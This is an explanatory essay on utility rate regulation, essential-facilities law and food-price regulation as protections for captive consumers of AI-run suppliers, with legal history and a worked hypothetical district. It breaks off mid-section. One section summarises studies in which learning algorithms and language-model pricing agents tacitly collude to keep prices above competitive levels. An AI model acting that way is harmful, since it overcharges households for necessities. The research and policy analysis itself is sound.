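# Utility rate regulation and essential-facilities law as protection for captive consumers of AI-run suppliers

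## Captive consumers and suppliers run by AI

Utility rate regulation is the area of public law in which a government body sets or approves the prices of firms that supply electricity, water, gas and similar services. Two other bodies of law usually accompany it. A duty to serve requires a supplier to serve everyone in its area who applies, on reasonable and equal terms. Essential-facilities law, a part of antitrust law, can require a firm to let its rivals use an asset, such as a transmission line, that they need and cannot practically duplicate. All three address the problem that some people must buy a necessity from one seller.

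These laws have always governed firms run by human managers. AI systems may take over those managers' decisions, and it is an open question whether the same laws would then protect people who buy power, water and food from such firms.

A captive consumer is a buyer who needs a good and has no practical alternative to one seller. Almost any household could buy a diesel generator or have water trucked in, but very few do, because these alternatives cost several times the ordinary bill. The bypass cost is what a consumer would have to pay to do without the supplier, for example by installing solar panels and a battery. The higher the bypass cost, the more captive the consumer.

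A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Economists write the condition as C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given output and q₁ and q₂ are any two parts into which rival firms might split it. Local wires are the standard example. Suppose the wires along a street cost $100,000 a year to own and maintain, and 100 houses share them, at $1,000 per house. If a second firm strings its own wires at the same cost and wins half the houses, each firm must recover $100,000 from 50 houses, or $2,000 per house, before making any profit.

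Captivity and natural monopoly often go together, but neither implies the other. A tenant whose landlord has signed up the whole building with one heating firm is captive even if ten such firms operate in the city. A cable television network may be a natural monopoly on its street even though its customers can switch to streaming or do without.

A commission is the public body that sets or approves a utility's rates. In the United States, most commissions are state agencies with wide powers over the firms they regulate. New York's statute on gas supply, published by the New York State Senate, allows the commission to set a rate for mixed gas that secures the company "a fair return". It also allows the commission to order cuts in the industrial use of natural gas, and so to decide who goes short.

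From here on, the term "AI-run supplier" means a firm in which AI systems decide prices, investment and operations, whoever owns it. The owners might be pensioners, a city or another AI. A digital mind is an AI system or an emulated mind (a human mind reproduced in software) that has interests or goals of its own. An AI-run supplier need not involve a digital mind, because a program with no interests or goals of its own can set every price in a firm by pursuing whatever target the shareholders have given it.

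### The markup rule and its missing ceiling

Most sellers lose customers when they raise prices, which discourages them from doing so. This restraint is weak for necessities. A family cannot put off drinking water until the price falls, and it has already bought a house, a refrigerator and a heating system that depend on the utility network. Economists measure how much buyers respond to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Estimates for household electricity are generally well below 1, particularly over periods too short for people to replace their appliances.

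Elasticity determines what an unregulated monopolist would charge. Let P be the price and MC the marginal cost, meaning the cost of supplying one more unit. To sell one more unit the firm must lower its price slightly on all the units it sells, so the sale adds less than P to its revenue; it adds P(1 − 1/e). Profit is highest when that sum equals MC. Rearranging gives the markup rule:

(P − MC)/P = 1/e

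In 1934 the economist Abba Lerner proposed measuring monopoly power by the markup as a share of the price. Suppose a good costs 5 cents a unit to supply. If the elasticity of demand is 2, the markup is half the price and the monopolist charges 10 cents. At an elasticity of 1.25 the price is 25 cents, and at 1.05 it is $1.05. As the elasticity falls toward 1, the price rises without limit.

The rule has no solution when elasticity is below 1. An elasticity of 0.5, for example, would require a markup of twice the price, which is possible only if marginal cost is negative. When e is 0.2, a 10% price rise cuts sales by about 2%, so revenue rises by nearly 8%, and the firm also saves the cost of the units it no longer supplies. A profit-seeking monopolist would keep raising its price while demand was that unresponsive, so a low elasticity at today's regulated price suggests that regulation is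 holding the price below the level the firm would choose.

It does not show how far below. Elasticity usually rises with the price, because people insulate the attic, turn down the air conditioning, and eventually buy different appliances. For much of what a household uses, falling demand would probably limit the price at some point. The argument is strongest for the first units of electricity, which run a refrigerator or a medical device, and for the first few liters of water a day. For those units, the price ceiling has to come from outside the rule.

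Bypass cost is one such ceiling. If a household can make its own power for 40 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), a seller who charges 41 will in time lose the customer. If e stays below 1 at every price up to that ceiling, the most profitable price is just under 40 cents. Because panels take time to install, a supplier can charge more than the bypass cost for some months, but it risks losing those customers for the twenty years or so that the panels last. Renters and people without savings or credit may have no bypass they could finance. The prices of panels and batteries can also rise, which would raise the ceiling.

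Income limits how much a supplier can collect from a buyer with no bypass. Suppose a household can spend at most B on power each year. Once the price P is high enough to take all of B, the household buys B/P units, and raising the price further brings in no more revenue. The supplier's profit, B − MC × B/P, where MC is the marginal cost per unit, still rises with the price because the supplier delivers less power for the same payment. Price increases stop being profitable only when the household can no longer live on the power it gets, or when someone intervenes.

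Few real monopolists have raised prices as far as the markup rule implies. Their managers worry about legislators, new competitors and their own standing in the town, and some would think it wrong. The rule leaves out these restraints, so it describes a pressure on prices better than it predicts them. Whether the same worries would restrain an AI-run supplier depends on what its AI systems aim at. But such a supplier could be much better than a human pricing department at finding the most each customer would pay. Hourly meter readings give a fair idea of who has solar panels and who is home all day with the heating on. A supplier that can price house by house could collect money that a human-run utility that charges everyone the same price leaves with customers who would have paid more.

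### The example district

In a hypothetical district, one AI-run utility supplies electricity over the only set of wires. Its customers are 20,000 human households and several data centers. Each household uses 10,000 kWh a year, for a total of 200 gigawatt-hours (GWh; one GWh is a million kWh). The data centers together use four times as much as all the households combined.

| Quantity | Figure |
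|---|---|
| Human households | 20,000 |
| Use per household | 10,000 kWh a year |
| Use by all households | 200 GWh a year |
| Use by data centers | 800 GWh a year |
| Regulated price | 14 cents per kWh |
| Bypass cost | 40 cents per kWh |
| Household bill at 14 cents | $1,400 a year |
| Household bill at 40 cents, same use | $4,000 a year |

The commission sets the price of electricity at 14 cents. If it lost control of the utility, the price to households could rise to about 40 cents, and a household that used the same amount of electricity would pay $4,000 a year instead of $1,400. All the households together would pay $80 million instead of $28 million. For a family with an income of $40,000, the electricity bill would rise from 3.5% of income to 10%.

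Those sums overstate the payment somewhat, because people would use less electricity at the higher price. With a constant elasticity of 0.2, each household would use about 8,100 kWh at 40 cents and pay about $3,240. The harm falls by less than the bill does, because the household also goes without 1,900 kWh it used to have.

Households buy a fifth of the power in this district. The data centers may not be captive in the same way, because a company can choose another site before it builds, and a large company can build its own generators. The data centers' demand is therefore likely to be more elastic than the households'. Under the markup rule, a utility free to set the most profitable price for each group would charge households the larger markup.

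### What utilities use AI for now

No known utility fits the definition of an AI-run supplier. Many use AI, however, and in 2026 public officials in several American states began trying to find out how much they use it.

New York went furthest. On September 17, 2026, its Public Service Commission opened an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities, as Robert Walton reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (2026). The companies must file "a complete inventory" of their AI uses and disclose the policies that govern them, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for AI governance, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Utilities must report twice a year and state whether each use involves classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their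 AI use* (2026). The commission gave them 60 days to file the first reports, which put the deadline in mid-November.

The publicly known uses of AI by New York utilities are fairly modest. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, listed facility inspections, outage modeling and customer service. Utility Dive reported that the New York Power Authority has used AI to analyze drone data on vegetation near its lines, and that National Grid has deployed a system called GridCARE to free up connection capacity for very large customers. But the commission wrote that the extent of AI use in utility operations "remains unclear".

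Arizona began earlier and asked for less. On March 24, 2026, Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened a docket, the formal file in which a commission collects evidence, on using AI to deliver energy and water "more efficiently and reliably". The Arizona Corporation Commission (2026) requested information from electric, gas and larger water companies on AI in planning and forecasting, storm response and equipment purchasing, and promised a workshop before the end of the year. The announcement describes the docket as an exploration of using AI in the daily operation of plants and distribution systems, and seems meant more to encourage that use than to scrutinize it.

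*Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (Roman, 2026) reported on October 13 that Connecticut Attorney General William Tong's office had petitioned the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority for a review. Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman, who represents ratepayers, joined the petition. According to Law360's *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, the petition relied on statements by two utility companies, Avangrid and Eversource, about adopting AI. The petitioners want utilities to report each AI system's objectives and level of human oversight, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*. Their list of subjects also includes outside vendors, advanced meters and the operation of power plants and water treatment works. The petition does not oblige anyone to answer, but it addresses oversight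 more directly than Arizona's request does.

These officials worry mostly about errors and leaks. The Greenwich Free Press reported that the Connecticut petitioners pointed to California wildfires that grew ten times larger than a utility's AI had forecast. New York's regulators listed hallucinations, bias and cyberattacks. None of these harms involves an AI that runs a utility well but for the benefit of someone other than its customers, which is the case that matters for captive consumers.

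Set against the three parts of the definition, the distance is large. On prices, none of the uses that officials named in the three states includes setting rates, which remain subject to human commissioners. (Commissions have started to use AI themselves, if only in small ways: the South Carolina Public Service Commission (2026) has put an AI assistant on its website.)

AI has come closer to running suppliers in investment planning. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, uses Google's AI tools for financial planning that feeds into a $10 billion budget for expanding its grid, Utility Dive reported. *Machine Learning Curves* (Rod Walton, 2026) described work by the Texas grid operator ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on using AI to plan the queue of new grid connections. These systems make forecasts and comparisons, but people approve the spending.

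The boundary is least clear in operations. Santee Cooper also plans to have AI agents "execute multi-step processes autonomously", though it declined to tell Utility Dive which processes. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said accountability and risk management would stay with human operators. Emerald AI, whose software relays utilities' requests for data centers to use less power, similarly told the publication that utilities "retain full dispatch authority".

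Such assurances can be no more reliable than the operators' understanding of what the software did. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. For now, this slows adoption because companies hesitate to rely on results they cannot audit. If they came to rely on such results anyway, a utility could gradually become an AI-run supplier in which humans sign every decision but none could have decided differently. An inventory of AI systems could miss this change.

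New York's order defines an AI system as one that works toward "a given set of human-defined objectives", as quoted by Utility Dive. This definition suits the software that utilities use today. Read literally, though, it would exclude a digital mind with objectives of its own, and a utility controlled by one might have nothing to list under the order.

For the 20,000 households in the example district, the first question is whether rate regulation, the duty to serve and essential-facilities law would work against a supplier whose prices, investment and operations are decided by AI systems, and so keep the bill nearer to $1,400 than to $4,000. All three depend on enforcement, so the second question is whether they would still protect the households if the regulators were digital minds too.

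## Which sellers of necessities can be regulated as utilities

The households of the example district buy water and food as well as electricity. A commission can protect them only from sellers whose prices the law allows it to set. From 1877 to 1934, American courts allowed price regulation only for businesses "affected with a public interest". Power and water companies plainly met this test, but most food businesses did not, because their customers could turn to a competitor.

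### From the only wharf to the price of milk

The phrase "affected with a public interest" goes back to Matthew Hale, an English chief justice who wrote a treatise on the sea and its ports in about 1670. According to Scheiber's *Affected With a Public Interest*, Hale described property that was privately owned but subject to public use, and therefore to a large measure of public control. Under Hale's rule, the owner of a wharf could ordinarily charge whatever his customers would agree to, but if every ship in the port had to use his wharf, his charges had to be "reasonable and moderate". The rule protected these captive consumers whether the Crown had licensed only that wharf or the port was so new that nobody had built another.

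The U.S. Supreme Court made this rule part of American constitutional law in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Munn & Scott ran a grain elevator in Chicago, a tall warehouse that stored grain on its way from railway cars to ships. An Illinois law of 1871 required such firms to get a license and limited their charge to two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. Munn & Scott charged more, had no license, and was fined $100. The firm argued that the limit deprived it of property without due process of law, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids.

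The Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, according to a summary from Oxford University Press. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that owners who devote property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use. Grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago's fourteen elevators on its way east. Nine firms controlled the elevators and agreed on storage rates, which newspapers printed every January. Waite concluded that the elevators might be a "virtual" monopoly. He conceded that legislatures could abuse the power to regulate, but thought voters should deal with that at the polls. Justice Stephen Field dissented, calling the majority's principle "subversive of the rights of private property".

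In later cases, the U.S. Supreme Court required less and less of a monopoly before it allowed price regulation. In *Budd v. New York* (1892), it upheld New York's limit of five-eighths of a cent a bushel on grain elevator charges. Two years later it allowed North Dakota to control elevator charges even though some 600 elevators competed keenly along a single railroad.

Kansas tried to go much further with a 1920 statute that declared the food, clothing and fuel industries to be affected with a public interest and gave a special three-judge court the power to settle their labor disputes. That court ordered the Charles Wolff Packing Company, a meatpacker with 300 employees, to raise its total weekly wages by more than $400. The company, which had lost $100,000 the year before, refused. In *Wolff Packing Co. v. Industrial Court* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company.

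Chief Justice William Howard Taft described three classes of business that states could regulate in this way. The first was railroads and utilities, which operate under a public grant and must serve anyone who asks. The second was inns, cabs and gristmills, which had been regulated by long custom. The third was businesses on which the public had come to depend, such as Chicago's grain elevators. These usually qualified because their service was indispensable and they could have charged exorbitant prices without regulation. Meat might be indispensable too, but national competition set Wolff's prices, and Taft wrote that "There is no monopoly in the preparation of foods."

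*Wolff* concerned wages, and Taft expressly left open whether food preparation could ever belong in the third class, though the case is often remembered as putting food beyond the reach of price regulation. The decision established that judges, rather than legislatures, would decide which businesses belonged in that class. The Taft Court went on to strike down price fixing for all property outside it, as the legal historian Robert Post recounts.

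That approach lasted until the Depression. In 1932 New York's dairy farmers were selling milk for much less than it cost to produce, and the next year the state created a board to fix milk prices. The board set the store price at nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents, and a court convicted him of undercutting the set price. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). The vote was five to four, according to EBSCO's *Nebbia v. New York*.

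Justice Owen Roberts held that the state could regulate dairy prices, although he agreed with Nebbia that the industry was neither a public utility nor a monopoly. He wrote that there was "no closed class or category of businesses affected with a public interest", and that "affected with a public interest" meant only that the state had an adequate reason to control an industry. A law fixing prices was valid unless it was arbitrary, discriminatory or plainly irrelevant to a policy the state was free to adopt.

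The order upheld in *Nebbia* set a minimum price to help farmers, which made Nebbia's customers pay more. But the statute also let the board protect consumers by setting maximum prices, and Roberts's reasoning covers those too. So since 1934, the main obstacle to regulating food sellers as utilities has been practical rather than constitutional.

### Why food was left to competition

Power and water reach a house through wires and mains, which are natural monopolies. Food arrives by road, which anyone with a truck can use. Households can also keep a month's supply of rice in a cupboard, which gives them time to look for a better price.

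People need food as much as they need water, so demand for food as a whole responds little to price. Demand at any one store responds a great deal, because shoppers can go elsewhere. In the markup rule, (P − MC)/P = 1/e, e is the elasticity of demand that the individual seller faces. Suppose e is 0.5 for all food but 10 for a single store. The store maximizes its profit with a markup of 10% of the price, whereas a monopolist over all food would keep raising prices until demand became more elastic. Competition among stores therefore limits food prices, as a commission limits electricity prices.

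Lawmakers have therefore mostly regulated the points where food has to pass through a few businesses. The Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921 covered stockyards, the pens beside the railways where farmers brought livestock for sale. A farmer often had only one within reach. The Act required stockyards to charge just, reasonable and nondiscriminatory rates and to file them with the Secretary of Agriculture, who could set different ones. Five large meatpackers dominated the next stage of the trade. The Act forbade packers to deceive sellers, discriminate unfairly or manipulate prices, but left the price of meat to the market. Taft wrote the opinion upholding the Act in 1922, a year before he wrote *Wolff*, and compared the stockyards to a throat through which the trade flowed.

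### Pricing software and tacit collusion

This arrangement assumes that food sellers compete. But sellers can keep prices high through tacit collusion, in which each avoids cutting its price because it expects the others to retaliate. Antitrust law mostly targets agreements, so it is hard to apply to sellers that never communicate. Among human managers, tacit collusion tends to break down as the number of sellers grows. Researchers have been testing whether the same is true when software sets prices.

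Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave each seller in a simulated market a Q-learning algorithm. The algorithm keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices that all the sellers charged in the previous period. After each period it corrects one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for next period)

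Here α sets the speed of learning and δ, which was 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The algorithms chose among 15 prices, at random to begin with and then increasingly by the table. They could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. The researchers measured the outcome by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ the profit if the sellers acted as one monopolist. With two sellers, Δ came to 85%.

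The high prices might have meant only that the algorithms had learned badly. To check, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its own price in the next period, and both then climbed back to the old level. The forced cut reduced the first seller's long-run profits by 3% to 4% on average, so undercutting was unprofitable. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, which gave future retaliation much less weight in the algorithms' decisions, the profit gain fell to 16%.

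The weakness of this result is that, at middling settings, the algorithms needed 850,000 periods to settle down, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2025 survey, reports little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. It also covers work in which enough random exploration removed the collusion.

Language models come already trained, which removes most of the delay. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw the past prices and its own sales, wrote plans for its next turn, and was told to maximize long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions, and both versions produced prices above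 the competitive level. The sellers earned close to monopoly profits under the version that merely repeated the profit goal, and charged less under the version that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

The agents' plans often included warnings against price wars. When Fish and colleagues reset the simulation and planted such a warning in an agent's plans, the agent charged substantially more, which suggests the warnings affected its choices. They report in the August 2026 version of the paper that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

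A town usually has more than two places to buy food, so the effect of adding sellers matters most here. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their agents were built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and were told to value future profits.

| Sellers | Q-learning: share of the extra monopoly profit (Calvano and colleagues) | Language models: price above the competitive level (Keppo and colleagues) |
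|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 22% |
| 3 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 56% | 11% |
| 5 | – | 3% |

The right-hand column offers little reassurance to a town with five supermarkets, because results depend heavily on the model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four sellers in a similar market, using each provider's cheapest model. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra monopoly profit, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none, but shoppers didn't benefit, because the agents' prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

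Differences between sellers can weaken collusion. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient agent with a short-sighted one, the price elevation fell from 22% to 10%. When one agent had less data about its rival's prices, it fell to 7%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed it, to 21%. Buying software from different vendors doesn't reliably help either. In Lee's experiment, only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average market of identical ones.

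Several results suggest that pricing algorithms do not always keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied identical goods, for which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Such goods are closer to flour or milk than the differentiated products in the earlier experiments were. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price, as did five of the seven with it. The results for language models depended on how the researchers deployed them. Agents that saw their rivals' past prices and posted a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that revised their pricing only every 25 periods, working from summaries, drifted toward competitive prices. Supermarkets publish their prices, and software can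 check them daily, so a grocer's pricing agent could easily resemble the first kind.

People may also set higher prices than software does. In the laboratory experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), prices in the last round of games were higher when participants had no algorithm than when they could follow its recommendations or let it decide. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites earlier findings that collusion gives way to competitive pricing when algorithms face opponents they did not train with. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that giving algorithms some knowledge of economics speeds up their learning but typically leads to competitive prices, though it also identifies a way to speed up learning without that effect. According to Fisher (2025), defenders of pricing software also argue that better demand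 forecasts may tempt cartel members to undercut the cartel when sales look strong.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German gasoline stations. In local duopolies, margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Like food, gasoline is a standard product that people buy often at posted prices. But rival supermarkets have a harder time following one another's prices because they sell thousands of products, while a gasoline station sells only a handful.

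Suppose each household in the example district spends $6,000 a year on food, at stores where AI agents set the prices. If those agents behaved like the ones in Keppo and colleagues' study, the markup would cost a household that bought the same food about $180 a year with five stores, $660 with four and $2,160 with three. The last figure is not far below the $2,600 that losing control of the electric utility would cost. These estimates use percentages from an invented market, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

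The experiments could understate or overstate how much food stores would raise prices. In Lee's market, about 24% of potential buyers go without the product at the monopoly price. People cannot go without food, so stores that had stopped competing might raise prices more than the experiments suggest. But high margins attract new stores and deliveries from the next town, which could hold prices down. When Calvano and colleagues let an extra seller enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60%.

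### What a commission could regulate in a food chain

A state could limit such prices without proving an agreement or, under *Nebbia*, a monopoly. But rate regulation suits supermarkets poorly. A commission can work out a fair price for a standard service that one firm provides from long-lived plant, whereas a supermarket sells thousands of products and its suppliers' costs change every week.

A store can also stop selling goods whose prices are regulated. A utility has a duty to serve, but Taft wrote in *Wolff* that an ordinary shopkeeper "may sell or not sell as he likes". Even the elevator owners in *Munn* could escape control by closing their elevators. If a commission set the price of milk below what it cost a store to supply, the store could stop stocking it. Price limits on a few staples might still be worth having in an isolated town with one grocer, provided they left the grocer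 a margin.

The better candidates are the modern equivalents of the grain elevator and the stockyard. A grain terminal, the only refrigerated warehouse within a day's drive or a region's only slaughterhouse provides a fairly uniform service, and a rival may find it too expensive to build another. A commission could set the fee per bushel, pallet or animal much as it sets the price of a kilowatt-hour. Farms, food factories and ordinary stores are too numerous, and their products too varied, for a commission to set their prices this way. If their software led them to stop competing, rules about the software would probably be more useful than rate cases. Keppo and colleagues suggest restricting the data that sellers share. The results of Bichler and colleagues imply that an auditor should examine how often an agent changes prices and what data it can access, as well as which model it uses.

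Regulating a warehouse protects shoppers only if competing stores use it. If one AI-run supplier owned both the district's only food warehouse and all the district's supermarkets, a limit on the storage fee would not protect shoppers, because the company would be paying the fee to itself and could take its profit at the checkout. The commission would have to regulate grocery prices or open the warehouse to rival stores on the same terms as the company's own, which would help only if rivals used it.

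## Cost-of-service regulation

American regulatory commissions mostly base the prices a seller may charge on the seller's costs. Under cost-of-service regulation, a utility may collect enough to cover its reasonable costs and pay investors a return on the money they have put into its plant. Investor-owned utilities regulated this way serve about three quarters of American electricity and gas customers (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025, *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*).

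The yearly sum that rates should bring in is the revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs, and the utility earns no profit on them. Customers repay investors for the plant over its working life through depreciation charges. The rate base is the value of the plant, usually its cost minus the depreciation customers have already paid. The allowed return on the rate base covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders.

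Suppose the utility in the example district has operating costs of $80 million a year, depreciation of $20 million, taxes of $12 million and a rate base of $400 million. If the commission allows a 7% return, that comes to $28 million, and the revenue requirement is $140 million. Dividing by sales of 1,000 GWh gives the district's regulated price of 14 cents per kWh.

The 7% is an average of two rates. Utilities typically borrow about half their capital and raise the rest from shareholders. If lenders charge 4.2% and the commission allows shareholders 9.8%, the average is 7%. The shareholders' rate, called the return on equity, averaged 9.84% in the electric cases that commissions decided in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026). In the example district, each percentage point of return on equity costs customers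 $2 million a year before tax, or about $20 per household.

### From filing to order

A commission sets these numbers in a rate case, which usually begins when the utility files proposed rates and supporting testimony. The case takes about ten months on average, and the new rates last until the next case, typically about three years later.

The filing relies on a test year, a twelve-month period whose costs and sales represent every year the rates will be in effect. A past test year uses recorded costs and sales, which may be out of date by the time the rates begin. A future test year uses the utility's own forecast, and the utility gains if it overstates its costs. Iowa allows forecasts but later checks them against actual results. Interstate Power and Light applied for new rates in October 2023, began charging them a year later, and then had to submit a year of results. The Iowa Utilities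 Commission issued its *Subsequent Proceeding Final Decision and Order* on that check in August 2026, nearly three years after the application.

During discovery, a mixed group of other parties can demand the utility's documents. In Florida Power & Light's rate case, the service list in Floridians Against Increased Rates' *Motion for and Notice of Intent to Seek Official Recognition* (2025) includes Walmart, gasoline retailers, charging companies, environmental groups, federal agencies and the state's Office of Public Counsel, which represents customers. Their requests can be very detailed. In a Kentucky gas case, the attorney general asked for an expert witness's work papers, including his spreadsheets "with cell formulas intact". The utility, Delta (2025), answered with a 250-page file.

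At the hearing, lawyers cross-examine the experts on each side. The return on equity is often the most disputed number, because nobody can look it up like the interest rate on a bond. In 2026 Baltimore Gas and Electric asked Maryland's commission to increase its electric distribution rates by $156.1 million a year, partly to raise its return on equity from 9.5% to 10.4%. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, replied in *Regulators should lower BGE's rates by $43.9 million instead of raising them* (2026). Its expert recommended a return of 7.3%, which the office said would save each electric customer about $110 a year.

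In its order, the commission accepts or rejects the disputed items, sets the revenue requirement and approves a schedule of prices. In the cases that Dunkle Werner and Jarvis collected from 1980 to 2022, electric utilities requested an average return on equity of 13.2% and commissions approved 12.3%. Many cases end in a settlement that the commission approves. When commissions decided cases themselves, they allowed returns about 0.3 percentage points lower than in settled cases, though the cases that settle may differ in other ways.

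### Which plant counts

A commission does not have to let a utility charge customers for everything it has built. Under the prudence test, the commission asks whether an investment was reasonable given what the managers knew when they made it. A prudent investment passes even if it turns out badly. Under the used-and-useful test, the commission asks whether the plant serves customers, no matter how sensible it once looked.

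The two tests conflicted in a Pennsylvania case. In 1967 Duquesne Light joined a plan to build seven nuclear units. After the Arab oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island, the partners canceled four of them, on which Duquesne had spent about $35 million. The state commission found every decision prudent and let the company recover the money from customers over ten years. But a new state law barred utilities from charging customers for a plant until it was "used and useful in service to the public", and Pennsylvania's highest court applied the law to the canceled units.

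In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the utilities' argument that the state had taken their property without just compensation. The Constitution sets a minimum for rates, because forcing a company to serve the public for too little in effect takes its property. But the Court judged the rates as a whole. Duquesne still had an allowed return on equity of 16.14%, and excluding the canceled units' costs cut its yearly revenue by only 0.4%. The Court warned against switching arbitrarily between rate-setting methods so that investors bore the losses on bad investments and missed the gains on good ones.

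The choice of test matters more when demand is hard to predict. Suppose the district's utility spends $50 million on lines and a substation for a new data center, but the data center then opens in another state. If the spending only has to be prudent, customers pay a 7% return and 5% depreciation on the unused plant, which is $6 million a year, or about $60 per household. If the plant must also be used and useful, investors take the loss, though they will want a higher return for that risk.

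A commission can also place the risk on the company that asked for the power. AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers around Columbus in 2023, when proposed projects came to more than 30 gigawatts. It later cut its forecast to about 13 gigawatts. Under a tariff approved in 2025, a data center of 25 megawatts or more must sign a twelve-year contract and pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* criticizes those terms for discouraging data centers based on an inflated forecast. But the terms greatly reduce the risk that captive households will have to pay for someone else's abandoned project.

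### What the plant is worth

The price of power also depends on how the commission values the plant on which the utility may earn a return. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), a case about Nebraska's limits on railroad rates, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company was entitled to a fair return on the fair value of its property. Courts were to consider what the property had cost, what it would cost now, the market value of the company's stocks and bonds, and its probable earnings. The Court did not say how much weight to give each factor. According to Gordon's *Smyth v. Ames*, the Court spent the next forty years reviewing rates under shifting standards of fairness.

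Which side the rule favored depended on whether prices were rising or falling. William Jennings Bryan, defending Nebraska's rate limits, wanted to value the railroads at what it would cost to rebuild them, because prices had fallen since their construction. After the First World War, when prices were much higher, the utilities adopted his argument.

The commission regulating the water company of Bluefield, West Virginia, valued its plant at $460,000, close to what it had cost, and allowed a return of 6%. The company's engineer valued the plant at $900,000 because construction prices had nearly doubled in five years. In *Bluefield Waterworks v. Public Service Commission* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court found both the commission's valuation and the return too low. It held that a utility may earn what investors in the same region earn on businesses of similar risk, and enough to maintain its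 credit and raise money, but has "no constitutional right to profits" like those of speculative ventures. Experts on both sides of rate cases still quote this standard.

Justice Louis Brandeis thought it was unworkable to base rates on the fair value of a utility's property. Utilities rarely sell their power plants, so the plants have no market price. A commission also cannot value a plant by its income, because that income depends on the rates the commission is about to set. Brandeis proposed instead that investors earn a return on the money they had prudently invested.

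The Court accepted that approach in *Power Comm'n v. Hope Gas Co.* (*Hope*, 1944). The gas company had earned about 9% a year on its actual investment and had been satisfied with its rates. That return was only 3.27% of the estimated cost of rebuilding its system, and the Court took this as a sign that the estimate was inflated. The Court ruled that a commission could use any method whose end result was reasonable. Rates had to let the company operate, attract capital and compensate its investors for risk. Most commissions have since used original cost, though Arizona's constitution still requires its commission to determine fair value.

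Rising demand from AI companies could make this old dispute important again. Suppose data-center companies would pay $1 billion for the example district's plant to get its generators and grid connection without waiting years for their own.

| Millions of dollars a year | Original cost ($400 million) | Fair value ($1,000 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 80 | 80 |
| Depreciation | 20 | 20 |
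| Taxes | 12 | 12 |
| Return at 7% | 28 | 70 |
| Revenue requirement | 140 | 182 |
| Price per kWh | 14.0 cents | 18.2 cents |

Under fair value, each household would pay $420 more a year for the same service. If the commission also calculated depreciation on the higher value, the price would be 21.2 cents. Under original cost, the price stays at 14 cents no matter how much the data-center companies offer, provided the law also stops the owner from selling the plant to them.

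Brandeis's objections have less force in this case because the $1,000 million is a real offer that doesn't depend on the rates households pay. The Supreme Court suggested in a footnote to *Duquesne* that the growing wholesale market for electricity might likewise give commissions an objective way to value plant and so make fair value practical again. States are therefore free to adopt or abandon original cost, and consumers have no constitutional right to it.

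Fair value can also favor consumers. If cheaper technology reduced the plant's value to $100 million, the return would fall to $7 million and the price to 11.9 cents, while customers under original cost would keep paying 14 cents. But households that can afford the cheaper technology can eventually install it themselves and stop buying from the overpriced, obsolete plant. They have no such alternative when their supplier's plant becomes valuable to someone richer.

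### How customers share the bill

The revenue requirement sets only the total to be collected, so a commission also sorts customers into classes and divides the costs among them, usually in proportion to some measure of use. The uniform price of 14 cents divides every cost by energy use, so households, which use 20% of the energy, pay 20% of the total.

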